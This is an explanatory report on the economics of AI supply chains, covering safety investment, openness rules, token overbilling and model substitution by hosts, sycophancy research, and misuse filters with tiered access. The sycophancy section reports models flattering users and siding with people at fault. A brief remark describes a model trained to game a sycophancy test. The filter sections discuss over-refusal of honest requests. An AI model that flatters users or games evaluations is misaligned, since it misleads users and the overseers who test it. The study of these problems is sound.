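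A moderate floor on the developer can correct the shortfall that fee bargaining creates. With 2,500 examples instead of 625, the developer is $625 worse off and the ten agencies together are $1,250 better off. Agencies may therefore have a financial reason to support regulation of their supplier even if it makes their chatbots no safer. However, Tsoy warns that very strict floors could lead deployers to refuse the model or the developer to leave the market.

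Higher fines for accidents increase *G*. Doubling *G* raises the agencies' target from 100 to about 141, while the developer's contribution stays at 625. Fines need no public money, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption.

Subsidies cost public money, and their effect depends on who receives them. If the government pays half the price of the agencies' data, their target also rises to about 141. Because the developer's data now saves the agencies less, the developer cuts its own from 625 examples to 156, and the agencies more than make up the difference. If the government instead pays half the developer's data costs, the developer collects 2,500 examples and the total stays at 100, so the combined data bill falls but the chatbots are no safer. Tsoy finds that a subsidy to the developer raises total safety only when the deployers have stopped adding data, and suggests recovering part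 of its cost through taxes on the firms that benefit.

### Why a weak floor does no damage here

Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to two simplifications by Laufer and colleagues, who assumed stylised quadratic costs and did not directly model competition and bargaining between firms. This can't be the whole explanation, because backfiring occurred under every form of bargaining that Laufer and colleagues simulated.

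Comparing the two sets of formulas suggests a more specific reason, though Tsoy doesn't give it. In the earlier game, the agency adds a fixed amount of safety, so the developer loses revenue by cutting back unless a floor makes the agency fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, the agency tops up safety to a fixed total even without a floor. The developer earns its fee by saving the agency work, and that saving is worth at least as much when the agency faces a floor.

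The timing of the price matters for the same reason. If the firms fix the split in advance, the developer's pay depends on the safety of the finished product. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has done its part, when the agency can see how much work is left for it to do.

Moving the bargaining in the earlier game to after the developer invests shows the effect. Every constant stays at 1, and the developer and agency split the gain from the deal equally through a lump-sum fee. The agency now keeps all the revenue, so it adds 0.50 to the developer's 0.25, and safety reaches 0.75. Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 0.70 on the agency. If the developer invested nothing, the agency would have to add the full 0.70 at a higher cost, and the developer's payoff would be 0.105. The developer gets 0.1875 by investing 0.25, so it still does. The same holds for every floor up to 0.75,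 so weak floors do no harm.

This variation changes the form of the payment as well as its timing. If the firms agreed on the lump sum first, the developer would have no reason to invest, so there would be no incentive for a floor to remove. A floor therefore seems to backfire in the earlier game only if the firms fix the payment in advance and tie it to the finished product's safety. A long contract that sets revenue shares for several future versions of a model would meet both conditions, but a price negotiated for an existing model would not. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures which arrangement is more common.

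### Price competition, quality competition and consumer surplus

A government can also try to improve chatbots by making the firms that sell them compete harder. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models this with one developer and two rival deployers, such as two makers of legal assistants. The developer charges for fine-tuning and for each use of the resulting model. The more data a deployer pays to fine-tune on, the better its product. The paper's analysis covers quality in general and does not measure safety separately, so its results apply to safety only to the extent that customers notice it and choose products based on it.

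In this model, the measure of success is consumer surplus, the benefit buyers receive beyond what they pay. Stronger competition over quality always raises it, because each deployer fine-tunes on more data. Regulators can encourage this competition by punishing false claims. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, acted against DoNotPay, which had marketed its product as a "robot lawyer". But stronger competition always lowers the deployers' profits and raises the developer's, so deployers have reason to resist such rules.

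Stronger price competition has a less certain effect. It makes products cheaper, but it also thins deployers' margins, so they earn less from each customer a better product attracts and buy less data. The developer responds by cutting its fine-tuning price, which restores some of the investment. Consumers gain overall only if computing or data preparation is expensive enough. When both are cheap, deployers would otherwise have invested heavily, and the loss of quality outweighs the lower prices. Deployers can earn more under stronger price competition when the developer's price cuts save them more than they lose in sales revenue.

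Qian and colleagues also examine subsidies for computing power, which several Chinese cities offer. Beijing's cover up to 30% of a firm's computing costs and Shenzhen's up to 50%. In the model, these subsidies always raise consumer surplus, but the gain exceeds the public cost only when computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy rate is not too high. Price competition and subsidies are thus useful in roughly opposite conditions. The paper's policy discussion recommends subsidies where costs are high, which contradicts its formal results. The formal results deserve more weight because they rest on a worked-out mechanism.

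In both this model and Tsoy's, the developer changes its behaviour in response to a policy aimed at someone else. A regulator who assumed access prices would stay the same would misjudge the policy's effect.

### When a developer must be more open

The same problem arises with rules on openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines openness as the information, tools and rights that make a model easier to adapt, from documentation to downloadable weights. In the paper's setup, a developer supplies one deployer in the first period and faces a rival developer in the second. Openness lowers the deployer's costs now, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. However, the deployer also gains experience with the first model that doesn't carry over to the rival's.

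The developer can keep the deployer only if the advantage of this experience is at least as large as the help the developer's openness gives the rival. If the advantage is small, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and loses the deployer. If the advantage is larger, the developer keeps the high fee and restricts openness to keep the deployer. If the advantage is very large, the developer charges a low fee and opens the model further, because heavy use in the first period makes the deployer stay.

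A rule that requires full openness can damage this last arrangement. It makes the rival's model so easy to adopt that the developer can't keep its customer, so the developer has no reason to keep its fee low. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the harm from the higher fee exceeds the later benefit of easier switching.

In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical settings, the fee can be 0.5 or 2.5 and openness can be at most 1.5. If the strength of learning is 0.26, the developer chooses the low fee and openness of about 1.41 without the rule, and the deployer's adaptation effort is 5.4. Under the rule, openness rises only slightly, the fee jumps to 2.5 and effort falls to 3.1. Second-period effort rises from 13.6 to 14.1, but the combined benefit to users and firms falls by about 3%. If the strength of learning is 0.25 instead, the same rule raises the combined benefit by about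 6%. The trap therefore exists in the model, but in this setting a small change in the strength of learning, which nobody has measured, determines whether the rule helps or harms. They also find that the trap can disappear when deployers can take their experience with them to another model.

They find that developers respond similarly to subsidies. If the government pays part of the deployer's fee, the developer may raise the fee by more than the subsidy and also restrict openness, so the deployer pays more and adapts the model less. The developer would find it harder to capture a subsidy for safety data this way, but in Tsoy's model it still takes a share through the bargained fee.

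### What changes with several developers

Tsoy's main model has a single developer. An appendix sketches a market with several developers, in which each agency starts with one and can threaten to switch. The threat lowers the fee but leaves safety investment unchanged, because the agency's saving from better data is the same as before. An open-weight model that the agency could fall back on has the same effect, but an agency that actually switches to it must supply nearly all the safety data itself.

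In the sketch, developers gain nothing by releasing a model before their rivals. However, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that competition for the market could push developers to release unsafe models quickly. Tsoy's result that competition encourages safety applies to competition among deployers, so it doesn't address this risk.

Safety can also affect which companies become developers. *Safety versus Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) studies this effect. According to Tsoy's summary, the paper assumes that a company can enter the market only if its model is safe enough compared with the others. Its main result, as stated in the subtitle, is that having to learn several objectives at once reduces barriers to entry. Tsoy's model instead concerns how much firms invest after they enter.

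### How far the results reach

Tsoy restricts the analysis to errors that shrink steadily as safety data accumulates, and excludes catastrophic risks. A rare disaster that bankrupts the agency, or that ordinary training data would not prevent, doesn't fit this pattern. The results therefore support claims about bad refund advice and toxic replies, but not about the gravest misuse. The calculations also assume that accident losses are small and that the foundation model doesn't give any one agency enough advantage to drive out the others.

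The main results are for identical deployers, so they understate what a floor on the developer's safety investment can do. Suppose one agency aims for a total of 100 examples and a careless one for 20, and the developer collects only 100 examples, which count as 10. If the developer must collect 2,500, which count as 50, the first agency's total stays at 100 but the second's rises from 20 to 50. Where deployers differ widely, a floor on the developer therefore protects the customers of the least careful ones. Tsoy's appendix on unequal firms gives the formula behind this calculation, though the main text doesn't draw the conclusion.

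Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement. Weak enforcement is less harmful here than in the earlier game, because if the agencies could ignore a floor of 150 without being caught, they would go back to 100, the level they chose without a rule.

A more serious weakness is that the agencies invest in safety only because accidents cost them money. If half the accidents went undetected, *G* would halve and the target would fall from 100 to about 71. The level of safety in this market therefore depends on whether customers can recognise a bad answer.

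## What users pay for and cannot check

A customer who can't judge an answer may also be unable to check the bill or tell which model wrote it. When the travel agency sends a question to a model, the model runs on the computers of a host, the firm that sells access to it. The host is either the developer or a cloud company running a model with published weights. It sees every step of the work, while the agency sees only the text and the invoice. This is a case of moral hazard, because the host can overcharge or serve a cheaper model without the agency noticing. Flattery is a different problem, because users may see exactly what they are getting, like it, and be worse off for it.

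### One answer, two bills

Models produce text in tokens, and hosts usually charge a fixed price for each one. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The host could report it as "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four.

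Suppose the host charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 to generate them. If it answers "Damascus" a million times and correctly reports two tokens per answer, it brings in $20, spends $12 and makes $8. If it reports four tokens per answer, it brings in $40, still spends $12 and makes $28. The extra $20 is all profit because the host generated no extra tokens.

Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. A dishonest host could advertise $8 per million tokens and report 25% more tokens than it generated. It would earn as much per answer as an honest rival that charges $10, and buyers who compare list prices would move to it.

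A host could make false reports harder by publishing the probability that the model gave to each token. Many hosts limit the model to its most likely next tokens, those whose combined probability reaches a threshold *p*, so a reported token outside that set would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the way to split a text into the most tokens while passing this check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a dishonest host only needs a split with more tokens than the true one. The researchers wrote a program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't.

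They tested the program on answers to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, a host could overcharge by up to 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the plausibility check over a wide range of profit margins. The program succeeds when the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, is above 1. Creative writing tools may use such settings, but a refund chatbot probably would not.

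These experiments show what a host could do, but they are not evidence that any host has done it. To the objection that reputation would deter cheating, Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have cheated customers who could not check what they bought, such as carmakers that falsified emissions data, and that many small hosts have little reputation to lose. These are good reasons to take the risk seriously, but they reveal little about how common overcharging is.

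### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues look for a pricing rule that removes the reason to misreport. Their argument relies on each single character usually being a token too. If the token "ascus" costs more than its five letters priced separately, a host whose model produced the five letters gains by reporting "ascus". If it costs less, a host whose model produced "ascus" gains by reporting the five letters. Hosts have no reason to misreport only if every token costs exactly the sum of its characters' prices. So if all characters have the same price, the only incentive-compatible rule that adds up prices token by token is a flat price per character.

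The host sets the price per character by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character in past answers. If a token averages four characters, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. A million answers of "Damascus" then cost $20, however the host splits the word into tokens.

The host now risks losing money on some answers. Text that averages only two characters per token would bring in $5 per million tokens, less than the $6 it costs to generate them. In an experiment with 600 multilingual prompts, a host that previously had a 40% margin still made money on 93.3% of answers from the small Llama model. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers to prompts in languages other than English. A host might respond by neglecting those languages, or it could charge more for scripts that are expensive to generate, since the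 rule allows different prices for different characters.

A host that charges by the character can still raise the bill by making the model wordier. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) implements five ways for a host to lengthen answers covertly, all of which substantially increased the bill while largely preserving the answers' usefulness. Padding is less profitable than misreporting because the host has to generate the extra text. In the example above, the host makes $4 on a million padded tokens and $10 on a million invented ones. The paper also proposes a test that needs only the returned text. The user asks for a longer answer and measures how much longer it gets. If the host is already lengthening its answers, the request has less effect than it otherwise would.

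Hidden text is harder to check. Some models write long reasoning before they answer, and the host may charge for it without showing it. A buyer can't count characters she never sees, so the per-character rule protects her only for the visible answer.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the usual price per token and proposes a statistical test that accumulates evidence of misreporting over many answers. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three recent auditing frameworks and found that a host with ordinary commercial resources could still inflate its counts, because the audits mostly compared the host's own reports with one another. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues argue that honest billing needs evidence from outside the host's control, for example from a third party that runs the request again.

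### When a cheaper model answers

A host can also save money by using a cheaper model than the one the agency selected. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a host that might sell access to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but serve one with 70 billion. The host might also quantize the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Some hosts may mean no harm, as when they reroute requests under heavy load. Whatever the host's intent, the agency's safety tests no longer describe the model its customers are using.

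In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. An endpoint is an address at which a host sells access to a model. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than $1. A difference doesn't prove that a host has swapped in a cheaper model, because hidden watermarks and faulty settings can also change the answers.

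Cai and colleagues studied what a host could get away with if it tried to avoid detection:

- Software that identifies a model by its writing style had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. It scored about 50%, no better than a coin toss, when it had to tell a model from its quantized version.
- Gao and colleagues' statistical test performed no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a quantized model.
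- Exam-style benchmarks barely registered quantization. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.84% after quantization.

The benchmark result also suggests that quantization may only slightly reduce answer quality on questions of that kind, but it doesn't show whether the model's safety behaviour changed. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

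Honest hosts also make audits difficult, because they use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these choices from the substitution of another model. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, then finds the single temperature that best explains the whole batch, since an honest setting tends to shift all the answers together. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising and raises an alarm if there are too many.

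The company tested this method with 200 requests per audit, which cost less than $0.16 in access fees. The table shows how often simulated audits caught a host that answered 10% of requests with something other than the advertised Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model served instead | Short answers, fixed settings | Ordinary answers, host's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
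| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |

*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the company had classed as honest. Even this low rate could produce more false accusations than correct ones if few hosts cheat. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hosts cheat, and the audit catches all of them but also flags honest hosts at the maximum rate of 6.9%. It would flag the 50 cheats and about 66 honest hosts, so a single alarm is a reason to test again.

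*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about which changes can be detected. Its measure of substitution was 0.53 when a host used a different base model and 0.04 when it only changed the temperature slightly. Reduced precision was a borderline case.

*API-TAIL* needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check closed models such as GPT or Claude. For those, an auditor can compare a reseller with the developer's own service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with those typical of different models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions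 correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the checks can't prove which model was running or that anyone meant to deceive, and they don't extend the result to the 14 services they didn't test.

When the developer of a closed model also hosts it, outsiders have no independent copy to compare it with. They can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but that shows only whether the service has changed. Stronger evidence requires the developer's cooperation. Secure hardware can certify which model is running, and in Cai and colleagues' test it reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. The buyer then has to trust the chip maker instead of the host.

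### When users reward flattery

Buyers would object to overcharging and substitution if they discovered them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, is harder to correct because users often like it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate agreement higher than correction, training makes the model more agreeable, even if nobody intended that.

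In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version.

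The problem went beyond that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including a GPT-4o version released before the withdrawn one, on 11,587 prompts. They took 2,000 of these from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

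Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), since a ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may flatter more or less.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured how flattery affects users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much approving replies changed average answers on a seven-point scale, compared with disapproving ones.

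| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style of reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Yet participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement.

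The experiments have no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving replies. This matters most in the live chat, where, according to the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts and told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified. Some of those users may have been right, so the live chat shows that a chatbot can shift people's judgement, but not that flattery made it worse. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where a crowd had already found the person at fault. All three experiments measured intentions after one session, and none checked whether participants later apologised or returned to the chatbot.

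If the effects do carry over to daily life, they harm third parties, such as the person who never gets an apology. The developer has little financial reason to consider that harm, because the user who caused it is satisfied.

Advertising could create a similar conflict, because an advertiser pays for the assistant to steer the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship in all twelve. The prompt did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and it helps only users who suspect that someone has paid for the recommendation.

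Advertisers and users may also disagree about what makes a good advertisement. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compare two versions of an answer that contains an advertisement. They choose which version they would be more likely to click and, separately, which feels more trustworthy and less manipulative. A developer that measured only clicks could choose the version that users trust less.

### What each party could change

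Hosts set their own billing rules, so buyers have little power to demand a price per character. An honest host could still benefit from offering one, because the offer would help buyers tell it apart from dishonest hosts. The honest host would keep the same average margin, while a dishonest host would lose the money it makes by overcharging.

Audits can make substitution unprofitable if the contract penalizes the host for failing them. Suppose the agency buys a billion tokens a month at $10 per million, and they cost the host $6 per million. By answering a tenth of the requests with a model that costs $1 per million, the host saves $500 a month. If a monthly audit catches this 69% of the time, as *API-TAIL* did in one of the settings above, a penalty of about $725 removes the expected gain. Losing the account, which earns the host $4,000 a month, would be more than enough. In the same setting,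 however, with ordinary answers at the host's default settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the previous release when it came from the developer's platform, so a penalty that depended on this audit would not deter that substitution. The audit prompts must also resemble ordinary customer questions, so that the host can't single them out.

To reduce flattery, Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers train models for users' long-term benefit as well as their immediate satisfaction. A developer could, for example, ask users a month later whether the advice had helped. This would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up ratings, and a developer that did it alone might lose users to a more flattering rival. In the models of safety investment in the previous two sections, safer products earn more or cost less. A less flattering product may be safer but earn less, so developers have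 less reason to build it unless a rule also binds their rivals.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release, using measures like theirs. Such a test would need to include cases in which the user was right, because a model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score on the Reddit posts. A developer under pressure to pass could train its model to do that.

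## Who bears the cost of preventing misuse

A flattering chatbot can harm outsiders without anyone intending it, whereas a fraudster intends the harm. The companies whose systems the fraudster uses may lose almost nothing. The fraudster who impersonated a small hotel in messages to its guests could have used the developer's own service, the agency's chatbot, or a model that someone had modified. The hotel and its guests suffer in each case if nobody steps in, but who is best placed to step in depends on which system the fraudster used.

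The developer can stop the fraud on its own service at lower cost than anyone else, because it sees the fraudster's requests, can compare them with requests from other accounts, and can close the fraudster's account. It pays for the filter and the staff who review alerts, and it loses the fees on whatever it blocks. Honest users also lose out when the filter blocks their requests by mistake.

The travel agency can usually prevent misuse of its chatbot more cheaply than the developer can. A booking assistant has no reason to write letters for a hotel, so the agency can limit it to travel questions with little loss to honest customers. The developer serves businesses of every kind, so it can't refuse hotel correspondence to all of them. But the agency would have to pay for the restriction and has little reason to do so. At $10 per million tokens, 100,000 tokens of fraudulent messages cost the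 agency one dollar, which goes to the developer. If the fraudster moves on to other companies' chatbots, only the developer could notice the pattern.

Once someone has modified a model, the cheapest way to prevent misuse depends on where the model runs. If the modifier retrains it on the developer's servers, the developer can pay to inspect the training data and test the result. If the modifier has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer intervene, so the modifier, or the host that runs the modified model, would have to pay for tests and filters that its customers may not want.

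### What it costs to block a request

Suppose the developer's service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 99 malicious requests and refuse 9,999 honest ones. Only about one refusal in a hundred would be justified, even though the filter is accurate, because malicious requests are so rare. If each wrongful refusal costs the developer 50 cents in lost fees and goodwill, the filter costs about $5,000, or about $50 for each malicious request caught. With 10 malicious requests instead of 100, each catch would cost about $500.

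The developer can also loosen the filter. The table adds two looser settings with invented catch rates. It assumes that each malicious request that gets through does $1,000 of harm, 10% of which falls on the developer through bad publicity and lost customers.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Honest requests refused | Cost of refusals | Harm let through | Total cost to everyone | Cost to the developer |
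|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Loose | 80 | 1,000 | $500 | $20,000 | $20,500 | $2,500 |
| Middle | 95 | 3,000 | $1,500 | $5,000 | $6,500 | $2,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 9,999 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $5,100 |

The strict filter costs least overall, but the developer prefers the middle one because it bears only 10% of the harm. Moving from middle to strict catches four more malicious requests for about $3,500, or $875 each. That is worth paying to prevent $1,000 of harm each time, but the developer itself would save only $100 per catch. If it bore 5% of the harm, it would choose the loose setting. A firm tightens its filter until the next catch would cost more than the firm itself would lose, so the smaller its share of the harm, the looser the filter. The average cost of $50 per catch doesn't show this, because the first 80 catches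 are cheap and the last few are expensive.

Refusals also harm users. If each wrongly refused user loses a further 50 cents in wasted time, the total cost rises to $11,000 for the strict filter and $8,000 for the middle one, so the middle setting is now the best overall. The developer then chooses the right setting only because the misuse harm it doesn't bear happens to offset the user losses it ignores. If a scandal made it bear all of the harm while it still ignored its users' losses, it would choose the strict filter and block too much.

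The developer doesn't know how many malicious requests its filter has missed. Refused customers complain the same day, while the developer may learn of the harm from a missed request months later or never. The drawbacks of a strict filter are therefore easier to see than its benefits, which pushes the developer towards a looser one.

### A filter that starts strict

Anthropic started with strict safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers run alongside the model to detect risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival's, and intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company conceded that they were stricter than ideal.

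Fable 5's classifiers at first blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but considered the possible misuse catastrophic, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing it with the broad filter gave programmers and lawyers earlier access, while the burden fell on biologists and on patients asking about their lab results.

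Anthropic reduced the cost of wrongful blocks by sending blocked requests to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. If a wrongful block then costs the developer and the user 10 cents each, instead of 50, the strict filter in the example costs everyone together $3,000 and the middle one $5,600, so the strict filter is again the better choice overall. The developer would still choose the middle filter, which costs it $800, while the strict one costs it $1,100. These figures assume that the weaker model gives a malicious user no useful help, but Anthropic claims only that it gives less.

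In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer interventions in its own tests. In September it released an updated model, Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the filter became. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no catch rates in the announcement.

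Competition probably encouraged these changes. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one founder's account, but it suggests that the cost of a wrongful refusal includes later business lost to rivals. If so, the example's 50 cents is too low for a developer with close competitors, and that developer would choose a looser filter.

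The filter setting also depends on how much harm a missed request can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the updated model explains that the company kept a wide safety margin on cybersecurity, knowingly blocking some harmless uses, because the model had become more capable. In the example, a stricter filter would likewise be worthwhile if each missed request did more harm.

### One model, several levels of access

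A single filter treats a security engineer and an anonymous stranger alike, but a developer that can tell them apart can give each a different filter. Anthropic releases one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for customers Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra with different safeguards through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the "critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

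| Version | Who can use it | What its safeguards allow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Finding software vulnerabilities, but not writing exploits (code that takes advantage of them); professional biology research goes to a weaker model |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, at launch only in certain US organisations | Professional work in the customer's approved field |
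| GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards | Ordinary customers, and most customers approved for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier | Secure coding and general defensive work |
| GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals for advanced, authorised security testing |

OpenAI loosened Astra's restrictions gradually. A small group of trusted testers got Astra's strongest cyber functions first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Daybreak customers could use the launch version for common defensive tasks but not to develop exploits. The table uses the later terms on OpenAI's help page.

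OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of an earlier generation of models on advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. An approved account is therefore valuable to its owner and to anyone who steals it.

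Tiers don't protect a developer or its customers from a government that objects to the model itself. On 12 June, days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both models under a US export control directive. The suspension also cut off customers who had never asked either model about biology or security. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported their return on 3 July.

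### What vetting changes for each party

Vetting lets the developer keep a strict filter for strangers without losing its professional customers. Suppose 100 security firms receive about 5,000 wrongful refusals, half of the strict filter's total, and checking each firm costs the developer $20. If each wrongful refusal costs the developer 50 cents and the user 50 cents, avoiding these refusals saves the developer $2,500 and the firms $2,500. After paying $2,000 for the checks, the developer gains $500, and the developer and firms together gain $3,000.

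Suppose malicious users gain access to some of the approved accounts and send requests that the strict filter would have stopped. If each request does $1,000 of harm, three cancel the gain. The developer bears only $100 of each loss, so after four requests it still profits, even though everyone together is $1,000 worse off. A developer that vets its own customers will therefore tend to check them less carefully than outsiders would want, for the same reason that it sets its filter too loose.

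Approved customers have more reason to behave well than anonymous ones because they have something to lose. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and makes them sign legal attestations. It also requires individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, which make a stolen password less useful. The looser filter is off by default, and customers turn it on for the requests that need it. This limits the damage if somebody leaves a session open or hijacks an automated system.

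Usage terms are easy to write, but the developer has to detect a breach before it can enforce them. They do little to deter a fraudster who can open a new account in minutes, but more to deter a firm that would have to pass another review to get one. Identity checks make usage terms more effective because they make accounts harder to replace.

OpenAI's terms also bar approved customers from reselling Daybreak access or using it in products for their own customers, which prevents deployers from passing the looser filter on to people OpenAI has not approved. The restriction burdens honest deployers too, because a security firm that wants to build Daybreak into a product it sells must go through a separate partner programme.

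Other honest users bear a heavier burden. A check takes mostly the same time and money for a large bank as for a lone researcher, so it is harder on the researcher. OpenAI doesn't take applications for Daybreak Red from individuals, with some exceptions. Researchers outside the approved group may find the same vulnerabilities as those inside it, but they must work with the strict filter. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

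Vetting also gives developers power over firms that may compete with them. OpenAI sells security tools under the Daybreak name, and Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Each company decides which other security businesses may use the model behind its own product. This gives both an incentive to turn rivals away, though it is not evidence that either has done so. Having an outside body set the admission criteria would remove the conflict.

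Monitoring for misuse reduces customers' privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic, including that of business customers, to be stored for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an alternative that Anthropic offers businesses, in which the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer by default carries out any human review. This restores businesses' privacy, but it also means a firm must investigate its own staff, and it may be reluctant to find or report misuse that would lead to it losing access.

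### Three ways to deal with modifiers

All these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. In the safety-floor game described earlier, a rule on the developer gave customers little protection if another firm could remove the required safeguards. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider how governments could close this gap. Their definition of downstream developers includes anyone who retrains someone else's foundation model or builds tools around it that extend what it can do.

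A government could require modifiers, for example, to register, test the modified model or avoid training on data about dangerous materials. Regulators could then act directly against a modifier instead of waiting for the developer to act. Well-meaning modifiers would know what the law expected of them, and even a simple register would show regulators who modifies models and why.

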